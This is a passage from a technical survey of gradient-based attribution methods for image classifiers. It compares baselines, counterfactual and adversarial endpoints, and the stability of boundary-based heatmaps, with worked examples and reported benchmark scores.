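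A counterfactual explanation describes how an input would have to differ for the model to decide otherwise. In everyday use, the word suggests a realistic alternative, such as a loan application with a higher salary. Yet the same optimisation finds both counterfactuals and adversarial examples. It looks for an input $x'$ that is close to $x$ and whose output is close to a desired output:

$$\min_{x'}\; d(x, x') + \lambda\, d'\big(f(x'), y_{\text{des}}\big)$$

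Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, conclude that the two are formally equivalent and differ only in what the features mean to people. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, disagrees and gives separate definitions, in which $f(x)$ is the predicted class:

- An alternative to $x$ is any input $x'$ with $f(x') \neq f(x)$.
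- A counterfactual is an alternative at the smallest possible distance from $x$.
- An adversarial example is an alternative within a chosen distance $\varepsilon$ whose predicted class differs from its true label.

Freiesleben supports the distinction by imagining a classifier that never makes a mistake. Given an image of a 3, one can still search for the closest image that the classifier calls a 9, and the result will be a real 9 that looks like the original 3. This image is a counterfactual, but the classifier has no adversarial examples.

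Neither definition requires realism, which Freiesleben treats as a property users may want from either kind of input, depending on their purpose. By these definitions, BIG searches for a counterfactual. In a standard image model, the result is almost always also an adversarial example, because the picture still shows the original object. AGI's large steps can take it well past the closest alternative, so its endpoint is usually an adversarial example but not a counterfactual.

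A counterfactual farther from the input than necessary can mislead. Suppose a bank's model would approve a loan if the applicant earned more, and a more distant counterfactual also changes the applicant's gender, which the model ignores. An applicant shown the more distant one might think gender had mattered. A path attribution avoids this mistake because it gives no credit to features the model ignores. It still gives credit to features that affect the output but didn't need to change.

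A search among images finds mistakes easily because, as Freiesleben points out, training images fill only a tiny part of pixel space and images of different classes lie far apart. The closest input with another label is therefore likely to be one on which the model is unreliable. He doubts that a better distance measure would solve the problem, because two nearly identical pictures would be close under any sensible measure.

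Searches for adversarial examples and for counterfactuals can be hard to tell apart. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which popular methods of each kind are equivalent and derives limits on how far apart their solutions can be. A method needs something beyond the basic search to make its endpoint realistic.

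### IG²: moving towards another image's features

As described earlier, IG² changes the input step by step to bring its features $\phi(x)$ closer to those of $x^r$, a reference image from another class. Each step follows the pixel gradient of the distance $D(x) = \|\phi(x) - \phi(x^r)\|$, scaled to a fixed length. After a set number of steps, the last image becomes the baseline. Each score is therefore a sum of products of two gradients:

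$$\sum_j \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_i}\cdot\frac{\partial D}{\partial x_i}\cdot\frac{\eta}{W_j}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $W_j$ is the length of the gradient of $D$. A pixel gets a positive attribution when the change that brings the image closer to the reference also lowers the predicted class's score.

Zhuo and Ge illustrate how their method differs from IG with $f = \max(x_1, x_2 - 1)$ at the input $(3, 3)$. On the straight line from $(0, 0)$, $x_1$ is always larger than $x_2 - 1$, so IG gives $x_2$ zero attribution. Their path ends at $(0, 1)$ and gives both features credit. Crediting both fits the counterfactual question, since the output can't fall from 3 to 0 unless both features fall.

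On ImageNet, IG² had an insertion score of 0.656, compared with 0.557 for Expected Gradients, which uses real images directly as baselines. The deletion scores were almost the same, at 0.115 and 0.116. On TREC, a question-classification dataset, the insertion scores were also close, at 0.942 and 0.940. Building a baseline from the input therefore seems to improve insertion scores on photographs, but makes little difference on the other two measures. The comparison includes no boundary-based method.

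The endpoint's realism is also doubtful. Zhuo and Ge argue that the endpoint lies close to the data of the other class, but the procedure only matches features and doesn't constrain how the picture looks. A standard network's features can change greatly while the picture hardly changes, which makes adversarial examples possible. Zhuo and Ge describe the optimisation as that of an attack without the distance limit, but they call the endpoint neither a canonical counterfactual nor an adversarial attack. In Freiesleben's terms, it is an alternative if the label has changed, which the algorithm doesn't check.

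### Paths inside a generative model

A generative model can impose realism more directly. It turns a short list of numbers, the latent code, into an image, and a small change to the code usually gives another plausible image. Latent Integrated Gradients, which comes from a system for medical images called MedXGAN, uses this property. As Sobieski and Biecek (2024), in *Global Counterfactual Directions*, describe it, MedXGAN trains a generative network together with the classifier and edits the input into a plausible image whose output is close to zero. It then moves gradually from one latent code to the other, decodes each code into an image $x^k$, and computes

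$$\frac{x_i - x'_i}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial f(x^k)}{\partial x_i}$$

This formula suits a straight line in pixel space, but a straight line between latent codes is usually curved in pixel space, so the scores need not satisfy completeness. For example, let $f = x_1x_2$ and let the path run from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ through the points $(t, t^2)$. The average gradient is $(\tfrac13, \tfrac12)$, so the scores add up to $\tfrac56$ although the output rises by 1. Multiplying each gradient by the change at that step, as an ordinary path method does, gives scores of $\tfrac13$ and $\tfrac23$, which add up to 1.

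Sobieski and Biecek extend the method to classifiers whose gradients are unavailable. They use a diffusion autoencoder, which stores the main content of an image in a code of typically 512 numbers. They use variations on a single face to find a direction in this code that changes the classifier's decision for almost any face. On CelebA-HQ, one such direction reversed the decision about age for 96.0% of images and the decision about smiling for 97.5%.

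To get attributions without gradients, they replace each derivative with the change in output between neighbouring images divided by the pixel's change:

$$\frac{x_i - x'_i}{m-1}\sum_{k=1}^{m-1}\frac{f(x^{k+1}) - f(x^k)}{x_i^{k+1} - x_i^k}$$

But all the pixels change together, so this ratio assigns the whole change in output to every one of them. If a pixel changes at a steady rate, the pixel values cancel and its score is simply $f(x) - f(x')$, however much the pixel changed. Scores differ between pixels that change only because of how unevenly they change. In the published example, the heatmap emphasises the teeth of a smiling woman, as one would hope, but the formula doesn't explain why.

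*Manifold Integrated Gradients* (MIG) uses the proper path integral and also chooses the latent path more carefully. Its generative model is a variational autoencoder, whose decoder $g$ turns a code into an image. The length of a latent path $\gamma$ is the total change in the decoded image along it,

$$\int_0^1 \big\|J_g(\gamma(t))\,\gamma'(t)\big\|\,dt$$

where $J_g$ is the Jacobian of the decoder. The method finds the shortest such path, called a geodesic, and adds up the classifier's gradients along the decoded images. In the published example, a dog's nose appears before the rest of the dog, whereas IG brightens every pixel at the same rate.

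MIG had lower infidelity than IG on photographs of pets (1.86 versus 7.65) and flowers (3.46 versus 15.26). Infidelity is the squared error when the attribution scores are used to predict how the output responds to perturbations of the input. Averaging IG over noisy copies of the image gave 4.30 on pets and 9.81 on flowers.

These are large improvements, but the setting favours the method. The researchers trained the classifiers on images that the autoencoder had reconstructed, so the models had learned from the same kind of image that the path passes through. The path still starts at a black or white image, which the autoencoder couldn't reproduce well until the researchers added such images to its training data. MIG therefore makes the path more realistic but keeps the same artificial baseline, and the experiments don't test a realistic counterfactual as the endpoint.

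Other methods change the path or the baseline. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* describes one that takes its intermediate images from a diffusion model and another that combines Guided IG with a path near the manifold. *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes a method that picks the baseline so that the explanation itself points along the manifold.

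However, a geodesic need not stay near the data. Salek and Enguehard derive their distances from the explained model's Jacobian, so their paths depend on how the model responds rather than on what real images look like. They want to rule out cancellation, where positive and negative contributions from the same feature offset each other along the path, and they prove that a path avoids cancellation exactly when it is a geodesic under their distance.

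### Local Path Integration: real images as references

A simpler way to get a realistic endpoint is to use real images. Expected Gradients uses random training images, most of which have little to do with the input. In *Local Path Integration for Attribution*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) choose training images for which the model gives similar outputs.

A distant baseline can make IG rank features inconsistently. Suppose that a function equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both features are at most 1, and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. From a zero baseline, IG gives $(2.5, 3.5)$ at the input $(1.5, 1.5)$ and $(10, 6)$ at $(4, 4)$. The same linear formula applies at both inputs, with $x_1$ three times as important as $x_2$, but IG ranks $x_2$ higher at the first input and $x_1$ higher at the second. A baseline in the same linear region would prevent this, provided that both features differ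 from it by the same amount.

To find references, Yang and colleagues run the model on the training set and group the images by their class scores, into nine groups for VGG-16 and seven for ResNet-34. They divide each group into clusters and keep the most central image of each as a reference. For a new input, the method finds the group it belongs to and averages attributions over that group's references, giving more weight to those from larger clusters.

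Images with similar outputs may lie in different linear regions, and each group is broad because 1,000 classes are divided into only seven or nine groups. The references are realistic, but the straight lines from them to the input pass through blends of two photographs. The method therefore only loosely meets the example's condition.

Yang and colleagues compared real and adversarial references on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They allowed 20 steps or samples for each of the methods below, which limited AGI to one random target class.

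| Method | Reference | Insertion, VGG-16 | Insertion, ResNet-34 | Deletion, VGG-16 | Deletion, ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | Black image | 0.425 | 0.489 | 0.222 | 0.425 |
| Expected Gradients | Random training images | 0.443 | 0.526 | 0.180 | 0.259 |
| AGI | Adversarial example | 0.484 | 0.531 | 0.184 | 0.278 |
| Local Path Integration | Training images with similar outputs | 0.487 | 0.547 | 0.175 | 0.257 |

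Local Path Integration did best of the four in every column, but its lead over AGI was small, especially on VGG-16. AGI beat Expected Gradients on insertion but did worse on deletion. On these tests, a realistic reference has no clear advantage over an adversarial one, and how the reference relates to the input seems to matter at least as much as whether it is realistic. On ResNet-34, a plain saliency map had the lowest deletion score of any method, 0.175.

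### SIGMA: following confidence down at random

Henry, Ruget and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution*, don't ask the user for a baseline, a target class or a reference image. Their method, SIGMA, perturbs the image until the model loses confidence in its prediction. At each step it draws a random pattern $\Delta$ with a value of 1 or −1 for every pixel value, adds the pattern to the image and subtracts it, and compares the resulting confidences:

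$$x \leftarrow x - a\,\frac{f(x + c\Delta) - f(x - c\Delta)}{2c}\,\Delta$$

The image thus moves along the random pattern in whichever direction lowers the confidence, and the process stops when the confidence falls below 1%. After each step, SIGMA computes the gradient $g_k$ at the new image and rescales it so that its entries add up to the drop in confidence:

$$A = \sum_k g_k\,\frac{f(x_{k-1}) - f(x_k)}{\sum_i g_{k,i}}$$

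Henry and colleagues average the result over seven random paths. The rescaling is meant to reduce the influence of regions where the confidence hardly changes. It also guarantees completeness, but only formally, since a map of random numbers would also satisfy completeness after the same rescaling. A path integral satisfies completeness because it multiplies each gradient by the change in the pixel, a step SIGMA omits.

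The division can also distort the scores. Suppose that the confidence drops by 0.1 and two pixels have gradients of 0.5 and −0.4. The gradients sum to 0.1, so the scores are also 0.5 and −0.4. If the second gradient is −0.49 instead, the sum shrinks to 0.01 and the scores become 5 and −4.9. If it is −0.6, the sum is −0.1 and the scores are −0.5 and 0.6, with both signs reversed.

SIGMA does not use a chosen baseline, and its paths end at images that look like noisy versions of the original and remain recognisable to people. In one example, seven paths from a goldfish image ended at images that the model classified as a loggerhead turtle, a tiger shark or a hammerhead, although their features lay outside the clusters for those classes. These endpoints are adversarial examples, and they are less realistic in feature space than the endpoints IG² is designed to produce.

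On 1,000 ImageNet images, Henry and colleagues measured how quickly the model regains confidence as the highest-scoring pixels appear. Higher scores are better. SIGMA led narrowly on three convolutional networks. On ResNet50, for example, it scored 0.60, against 0.59 for IG² and 0.53 for IG. On a vision transformer, IG was slightly ahead, at 0.76 to 0.75.

On 1,000 lung scans with a marked nodule, IG's highest-scoring pixel fell inside the marked area 94% of the time, compared with 58% for SIGMA. Nodules are bright spots against dark lung tissue, so a black baseline probably suits them. IG² scored 34% on the lung scans and 14% on X-rays of luggage, which suggests that its success on ImageNet doesn't easily transfer to other kinds of images when the references are random. None of these comparisons includes a boundary-based method.

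### Reveal-IG: a path through distributions

Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, question whether a path should consist of single images at all. At each stage, their method, Reveal-IG, considers a whole distribution of images and uses the model's average output over it. Let $q_\theta$ be a distribution with parameters $\theta$. The method integrates the gradient of

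$$G(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim q_\theta}[f(z)]$$

with respect to $\theta$. For a picture, each pixel value has its own normal distribution. The path starts with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, in the units to which the images have been normalised. It ends with the pixel's actual value as the mean and a standard deviation of 0.25. A pixel's score combines the effect of moving its mean with the effect of narrowing its spread. The picture thus emerges gradually from noise.

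The motivation is that a single path can pick up influences far from the input. Murphy and Shrestha show this with a function of two features that has one local bump. They moved the bump around a circle while explaining the same distant point. IG's scores changed sharply when the bump crossed the line from the baseline to that point. Reveal-IG's scores also changed, but much less, because averaging over a wide area dilutes the bump's effect.

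Each method was scored on 1,000 ImageNet images by its insertion score minus its deletion score. With pixels ranked by the absolute value of their attributions, Reveal-IG scored 0.196 on ResNet-50, about the same as the best method, Blur IG, which starts from a blurred copy of the input and scored 0.199. With pixels ranked by positive attributions only, Reveal-IG scored 0.234, and the next best method, Guided IG, scored 0.104. The main advantage of Reveal-IG is thus that it separates evidence for a class from evidence against it. Boundary-based methods are weakest at this, since most of them lose the sign of the gradient, but the comparison doesn't include them.

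Reveal-IG treats pixels as independent, so the model receives unrealistic images covered in random noise throughout. Its completeness applies to the average output, not to the output for the clean photograph. It is also slower than IG, taking about 1.1 seconds per image compared with 0.165 seconds for the same number of steps.

On three tabular datasets, Murphy and Shrestha draw each feature's value from the training data, so the method works even for models without gradients. It still treats the features as independent, so it can produce combinations that no real case would have. The results were more mixed than for images. KernelSHAP, which estimates each feature's average effect across many combinations of features, did better on several measures with a small fraction of the computation.

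### What realism costs

A generative model adds its own errors. When Sobieski and Biecek edited the smiling face, the generator also altered the woman's hair clip, eyes and nose. A person comparing the two images can't tell which of these changes the classifier responded to, so Sobieski and Biecek wanted an attribution as well as the counterfactual. Generators can also fail on harder images. On chest X-rays, a single direction reversed the classifier's decision for about 91% of images with pleural effusion but only 75% of those with lung lesions.

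Even a generator without such errors can hide what a model does. Ilyas and colleagues showed that standard networks use patterns that predict the label well but that people can't see. An X-ray classifier might, for example, rely partly on a faint noise pattern from one hospital's scanner. If the generator doesn't reproduce this pattern, no image on the path contains it, and the heatmap attributes nothing to it. An adversarial attack has a good chance of altering the pattern, because a small change to it would shift the prediction. Training the classifier on reconstructed images, as in MIG's experiments, avoids the mismatch but changes the model being explained.

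The better endpoint depends on who needs the explanation. In Freiesleben's loan example, a rejected applicant could have got the loan by having a higher salary and one fewer outstanding loan, or by claiming to own two more pets. The applicant needs the realistic answer, but the bank's engineers would learn more from the pet example because it reveals a fault in the model.

We may not need to choose between adversarial and realistic endpoints in advance. Senthilkumar's bachelor's thesis, *Are Neural Networks Robust to Gradient-Based Adversaries Also More Explainable?* (2024), cites Altmeyer and colleagues' argument that putting plausibility first can produce convincing counterfactuals that misdescribe the model. The thesis instead searches for counterfactuals that fit what the model has learned, then measures how far they lie from real examples of the target class. For small networks that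 classify handwritten digits, adversarial training made these counterfactuals more plausible, and stronger attacks during training increased the effect. For a table of housing data, the improvement appeared only near the decision boundary.

This approach treats realism as a finding about the model rather than a requirement for the explanation. A boundary-based method could do the same by showing the endpoint beside the heatmap and reporting the endpoint's distance from real images of the new class. If the endpoint looks just like the input, the user knows that the heatmap describes a change no person would notice.

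## How much the explanation depends on the attack and the boundary's shape

Showing the endpoint beside the heatmap is useful only if another run, or a nearly identical image, would lead to a similar endpoint. A boundary-based explanation can change because the input changed slightly or because the analyst chose different attack settings. The shape of the decision boundary determines how much a small difference of either kind matters. When the input changes, the new heatmap may correctly describe the model's behavior at the new point, but if only the settings change, the difference comes from the method.

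### Two nearly identical inputs

Consider three classes with the scores

$$f_A = x_1 + x_2, \qquad f_B = x_2, \qquad f_C = x_1$$

Class A's score exceeds B's by $x_1$ and C's by $x_2$, so the boundary with B is the line $x_1 = 0$ and the boundary with C is the line $x_2 = 0$. At the input $(1.00, 1.01)$, the boundary with B is slightly closer, and BIG integrates from $(0, 1.01)$. At $(1.01, 1.00)$, the boundary with C is slightly closer, and BIG integrates from $(1.01, 0)$.

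| Method | Scores at $(1.00, 1.01)$ | Scores at $(1.01, 1.00)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of $f_A$ | $(1, 1)$ | $(1, 1)$ |
| IG from $(0, 0)$ | $(1.00, 1.01)$ | $(1.01, 1.00)$ |
| BIG | $(1.00, 0)$ | $(0, 1.00)$ |
| BIG's scores for both boundaries, added | $(1.00, 1.01)$ | $(1.01, 1.00)$ |

The inputs are 0.014 apart, but BIG moves all the credit from one feature to the other. IG's scores change by the same amount as the input, while BIG's change 100 times as much. For BIG, this ratio grows without limit as the two inputs get closer together on opposite sides of the line $x_1 = x_2$.

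The distance to the nearest boundary is stable because it can never change by more than the input moves. In the example, it is 1.00 for both inputs, but the nearest boundary point jumps by 1.43.

BSM doesn't jump in this example, because the gradient of the raw class score $f_A$ is the same everywhere. Replacing $f_A$ with its lead over the nearest rival, as a true boundary normal requires, would make BSM jump, because the gradient of the lead is $(1, 0)$ at the boundary with B and $(0, 1)$ at the boundary with C.

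Adding the scores for both boundaries removes the jump because the result no longer depends on which one is chosen. AGI similarly adds up attacks on several classes, but it samples those classes at random and can miss a rival class, which favours one feature as in the earlier symmetry example. The scores are then unstable because of the sampling rather than the input.

A sum over all boundaries also gives a distant boundary as much influence as a near one. A compromise is to weight each boundary by $e^{-d/\tau}$, where $d$ is its distance and $\tau$ sets how quickly its influence fades. With $\tau = 0.1$ and weights that add up to 1, the scores are about $(0.52, 0.48)$ at the first input and $(0.48, 0.52)$ at the second.

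An untargeted attack with small signed steps, such as MFABA's smooth version, also avoids the jump. It lowers both features by the same amount at every step and ends close to $(0, 0)$ from either input. Each feature gets about 0.27 of the increase in loss. But signed steps have their own discontinuity. A pixel moves up by a full step if its gradient is just above zero, and down by a full step if it is just below. The credit for that step is tiny in both cases, but the attack continues from a different image in each.

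BIG's explanation changes abruptly wherever the two nearest pieces of the boundary are equally close to the input. Exact ties are rare, but an ImageNet classifier has 999 rival classes, and its boundary with each can have many pieces. It is unclear how often real photographs are close enough to a tie for this to matter.

### Settings of the attack

The choice of norm can change which boundary is nearest and how credit is divided among the features. Suppose the predicted class leads one rival by $3x_1$ and another by $2x_1 + 2x_2$. At the input $(2, 1)$, both leads are 6. In Euclidean distance, the first rival's boundary is 2 away and the second's is 2.12 away, so an attack lowers only $x_1$, and attributing the lead gives $(6, 0)$. If distance is instead the largest change to any single feature, the first boundary is still 2 away but the second is only 1.5 away. The attack then lowers both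 features by 1.5, and the attribution is $(3, 3)$.

The step size determines how far an attack overshoots the boundary. Overshooting only makes AGI's last step too long, because AGI never uses the gradient at its endpoint. MFABA uses that gradient, so overshooting gives it a gradient from the other side of the boundary. AttEXplore and FAMPE have no rule for stopping at the boundary, so they can collect many gradients beyond it. Yavari and colleagues ran both with ten steps of 0.05. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, a pixel that always moves in the same direction changes by half its range.

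Randomness can change the explanation in several ways. Random starts can lead PGD to endpoints in almost perpendicular directions. BIG multiplies the average gradient by the displacement to the endpoint, so two runs could produce different heatmaps even if their gradients were identical. The random alterations in AttEXplore and FAMPE affect every gradient, though these methods don't choose among endpoints in this way.

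The number of altered copies also affects the scores of irrelevant pixels. AttEXplore gives each pixel the absolute value of its average gradient over $N$ copies. Suppose that a pixel's gradient varies between copies with standard deviation $s$ but averages zero in the long run. If the variation is roughly normal, the pixel's expected credit per step of size $\eta$ is

$$\eta\, s\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi N}}$$

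This is $0.80\,\eta s$ with one copy, $0.18\,\eta s$ with 20 and $0.10\,\eta s$ with 60. So a pixel with no consistent effect always gets a positive score, and its size depends on how many copies the analyst chose.

An attack can also fail to cross a boundary. BIG's search failed for 28% of images on the standard ImageNet model, and Wang and colleagues report a similar rate, 26%, for the most robust one. It failed for only about 1% on two other robust ImageNet models, which were trained against attacks that limit the change to each pixel. Adding the Carlini-Wagner attack and AutoPGD brought the endpoints closer but didn't raise the success rate on any model. A small change to an image could turn a success into a failure, and BIG's baseline would then switch from a point beyond the boundary to wherever PGD stopped.

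The same comparison reports the distance and success rate for each combination of attacks, but not how much the heatmaps changed. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini-Wagner attack cut the average distance from the input to the endpoint from 0.412 to 0.120. By the triangle inequality, the old and new endpoints are therefore at least 0.29 apart on average, more than twice the distance from the input to the new one. The heatmaps could still look alike if the endpoints lie in similar directions from the input, or they could differ completely. Wang and colleagues could have settled this by computing BIG from both endpoints.

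### What changing the settings does to the scores

AttEXplore and FAMPE report the most detailed tests of their settings. The table shows how the average insertion score on ResNet-50 varied when researchers changed one setting at a time. The two papers used different test procedures, so only the percentages can be compared between them.

| Setting | Values tested | Insertion score | Loss from best to worst |
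|---|---|---|---|
| AttEXplore: steps | 1 to 30 | 0.347 to 0.403 | 14% |
| AttEXplore: altered copies per step | 1 to 60 | 0.384 to 0.405 | 5% |
| AttEXplore: strength of added noise | 1/255 to 48/255 | 0.396 to 0.420 | 6% |
| AttEXplore: type of attack | 7 attacks | 0.261 to 0.402 | 35% |
| FAMPE: frequency weight $\alpha$ | 0 to 1 | 0.253 to 0.358 | 29% |

The numerical settings of AttEXplore matter little within a sensible range. Beyond five steps, the insertion score on ResNet-50 changed by only about 1%. Zhu and colleagues also conclude that adding altered copies improves performance, but the deletion score, for which lower is better, rose from 0.026 with one copy to 0.034 with 60. It also rose from 0.025 with one step to 0.034 with 30. Extra computation therefore improved results on the insertion test but worsened them on the deletion test.

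Changing the type of attack has a much larger effect. Replacing the spectral attack with any of six others lowered the ResNet-50 score from 0.402 to between 0.261 and 0.323. The largest loss was 31% on VGG-16 and 15% on Inception-v3. All of these attacks are designed to find images that the model misclassifies, so the attribution's score depends on more than whether the path leads to an adversarial example.

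A good setting of FAMPE's frequency weight, $\alpha$, for one model can be a bad one for another. Across models, the insertion score at the worst $\alpha$ was between 19% (MaxViT-T) and 36% (ViT-B/16) below the best. At $\alpha = 0$, which keeps only fine detail, MaxViT-T scored just 3% below its best, but ViT-B/16 had its worst score. In the example heatmaps for MaxViT-T and Inception-v3, the highlighted area spread out and lost contrast as $\alpha$ increased.

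The score changes gradually with $\alpha$, so a slightly wrong value has little effect on it. On Inception-v3, any value from 0.1 to 0.8 gave a score within 4% of the best. The best value varies between images, and no single value was best for more than 26% of the images on any network.

Choosing $\alpha$ for each image creates another possible jump. FAMPE picks the value with the highest of eleven trial scores, so if two values are almost tied, a slight change in the image can switch the choice. The quick trial picked the value that did best in the full test for 26% to 53% of images, depending on the network, compared with the 9% expected by chance.

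None of these tests measures how stable the heatmaps are. Two different heatmaps can have the same insertion score, and an average over 1,000 images can stay constant while the scores of individual images change. Analysts could test stability by running a method several times on the same image with different settings and computing the rank correlation between the resulting heatmaps. This test doesn't require a correct heatmap for comparison.

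To interpret a heatmap, readers also need to know the settings used to produce it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and asks researchers to report theirs, including the reference and the path. For a boundary-based method, the reported settings should include the attack, norm, step size, stopping rule, target classes and random seed. It would also help to state for each heatmap whether the attack crossed a boundary and how far away its endpoint was.

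### The shape of the boundary

The jump in the two-boundary example comes from a corner where two flat boundaries meet. A curved boundary can have a milder version of the same effect. Suppose that the nearest boundary is a distance $d$ away and has curvature $\kappa$, which is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that fits it best. Count $\kappa$ as positive if the boundary curves around the input and negative if it bulges towards it. If the input moves sideways by a small distance $s$, the boundary normal at the nearest point turns by an angle, in radians, of about

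$$\frac{|\kappa|\, s}{1 - \kappa d}$$

If an input lies inside a circular class region of radius 1, at a distance of 0.9 from the edge, moving it sideways by 0.01 turns the normal at the nearest boundary point by 5.7 degrees. For an input outside the circle at the same distance from the edge, the same move turns the normal by only 0.3 degrees. The boundary has the same curvature in both cases, but the inside input is close to the centre, which is equally far from every point on the edge.

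Zhu and colleagues also criticise the reliance on points near a boundary in the AttEXplore paper. They argue that such points are probably unlike the training data and more sensitive, and that an attribution method should avoid this sensitivity. They add that AGI's stability depends on the quality of its adversarial examples.

The concern is reasonable, but the paper doesn't measure how sensitive the gradient is near the boundary. One could test this by adding the same small noise to an image and to its adversarial example, then comparing how much the gradient changes at each. A larger change at the adversarial example would support the concern. This would be a bigger problem for BSM, which uses only the gradient at the boundary, than for BIG, which averages gradients over the whole line from there to the input.

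A second criticism of AGI, which also motivated MFABA, is that its targeted attacks may cross irrelevant boundaries before they reach the target class. The AttEXplore and FAMPE papers repeat this criticism, and Zhu and colleagues expect the problem to matter most when the classes overlap.

Suppose, for example, that the probability of "koala" is 0.90 at the input, 0.45 where the attack enters the region of "bear", and 0.10 where it reaches its target, "toilet tissue". AGI attributes the total drop of 0.80 to the pixels, but 0.45 of that drop, or 56%, occurred on the way to "bear". The heatmap labelled "koala and not toilet tissue" would then mostly reflect the drop in confidence on the way to a different class.

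Neither paper reports how often this happens. Recording the predicted class after each step of AGI would show it with almost no extra computation. AttEXplore and FAMPE may have the same problem, since they continue the attack after the label changes and could pass through several more classes.

### Changing an explanation without changing the prediction

Gradient-based explanations can be unstable even far from a boundary. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) showed in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* that barely visible changes to an image can greatly alter its heatmap while the predicted label stays the same. They tested three methods on 512 ImageNet images: saliency maps, IG, and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input. IG was the hardest to alter.

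Even random noise clearly changed which pixels scored highest. When each pixel value moved randomly up or down by 8 on a scale of 255, fewer than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average. That overlap is still far greater than chance would give, and the overall shape of the heatmaps hardly changed.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, altered images so that their heatmaps matched chosen targets while the model's output stayed almost constant. For instance, an altered picture of a dog could have the heatmap of a cat picture. This worked for six explanation methods, including saliency maps and integrated gradients (IG).

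They trace the problem to curvature. The gradient is perpendicular to the surface on which the model's output is constant, so the gradient's direction can change quickly wherever that surface bends sharply. For a network with smooth units, they prove that

$$\|n(p) - n(q)\| \le |\kappa_{\max}|\; d(p, q)$$

Here $n$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, $p$ and $q$ are two points on the surface, $d(p, q)$ is the distance between them along the surface, and $\kappa_{\max}$ is the surface's greatest curvature in the area.

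The theorem also applies to boundary normals, because a decision boundary is the surface where the lead over a rival is zero. For a boundary-based method, $p$ and $q$ are the boundary points nearest to two inputs. These points can be far apart even when the inputs are close together, as in the two-boundary example, so the bound allows a large change in the explanation.

We know of no direct test of such manipulation on BIG, AGI or their successors. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the manipulation of attributions as well documented, but the documented cases involve other methods. *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations* (2023) bounds how much an attribution from saliency maps, gradient times input or IG can change when the input moves by at most $\varepsilon$ and keeps its label. For BIG, no such bound can be small near a tie, where two boundaries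 are equally close. The input $(1.00, 1.01)$ is only 0.0071 from the line where the nearest boundary switches, so any bound for a larger $\varepsilon$ must allow all the credit to move from one feature to the other.

BIG may be less stable than IG because it averages gradients over a much shorter path. Averaging over a long path probably explains why IG was the hardest method to alter in the tests by Ghorbani and colleagues. On a 224 by 224 image, the random noise in those tests is equivalent to a Euclidean distance of about 12, roughly 22 times the average length of BIG's path on ResNet50, so every gradient that BIG uses for the noisy image would come from a different area than before. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different networks, but it suggests that averaging along BIG's path offers little protection against noise of this size.

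Attack-based methods with longer paths average over a wider area, which may make them more stable. But their paths depend on the gradients, so a change to the gradient at the input can redirect the whole path. IG's path stays almost the same when the input changes slightly.

Researchers could start by measuring sensitivity, which *Robust Explainability* (2021) describes as how much an explanation changes when the input changes insignificantly. *FAR* (2020) notes that attributional robustness has no agreed definition, but that most definitions assume similar inputs should have similar attributions.

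Whether that assumption is right depends on what the explanation is for. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that a saliency map correctly measures the network's sensitivity both before and after the change, so the change in the map reflects the network's own fragility. The same defence applies to BIG in the two-boundary example, because the nearest boundary did switch. An engineer studying how the model fails would want to know about the switch, but the heatmap would mislead a doctor who takes it to show which parts of a scan the model relied on, since the model treats the two inputs almost identically.

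This defence doesn't cover changes in the explanation that come from the random seed or a failed search. The model and the input are the same in those cases, so fragility in the network can't justify different explanations.

### Averaging and smoothing

Averaging over noisy copies of the input reduces the jump. If each feature in the two-boundary example gets normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, BIG's average scores are about $(0.50, 0.45)$ at the first input and $(0.45, 0.50)$ at the second. But this is slow, because every copy needs its own boundary search. BIG processed 0.37 images per second on ResNet-50 in the MFABA experiments, and at that speed 50 copies would take more than two minutes.

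*Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (2019) proposes averaging the heatmaps of several methods instead. This can reduce errors the methods don't share. But IG and BIG compare the input with different baselines, so it would be unclear which comparison their average describes.

Dombrowski and colleagues recommend smoothing the network before computing the explanation. They replace each ReLU unit with softplus, a function with a rounded bend in place of the sharp corner:

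$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac1\beta \log\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right)$$

A smaller $\beta$ gives softplus a rounder bend and lowers the limit on curvature. With $\beta$ around 1, heatmaps became substantially harder to manipulate, though not immune. SmoothGrad gave similar protection but needed 10 to 50 gradients, compared with one for softplus.

Using softplus in a boundary-based method means choosing which network to attack. The smoothed network has different boundaries, so an adversarial example for the original may not lie near any of them. Attacking the smoothed network avoids this mismatch, but the attribution then explains a different model. Softplus also wouldn't remove the jump in the two-boundary example, where the scores are linear and there are no ReLU units to smooth.

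Smoothing may also fail if someone has tampered with the model. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) trained models to have uninformative gradients while keeping their accuracy unchanged. SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM heatmaps for these models also became uninterpretable.

Another option is to change how the credit for each step of the path is divided among the features. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* describes Important Direction Gradient Integration, which counts only the part of each step that lies along the gradient. A feature's share of the change in output is then proportional to its squared gradient. On BIG's paths in the two-boundary example, this gives $(0.50, 0.50)$ for both inputs, but the jump disappears only because BIG uses the gradient of $f_A$. With the gradient of the lead over the nearest rival, the scores would again be $(1.00, 0)$ and $(0, 1.00)$.

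### Better searches and robust training

Combining several attacks, as BIG does, makes the endpoint depend less on the weaknesses of any one attack, but the endpoint still depends on the input. Even a perfect search, which always returns the nearest boundary point, can jump to a different point after a small change to the input if two boundary points are almost equally near. This happens in the two-boundary example, which assumes a perfect search.

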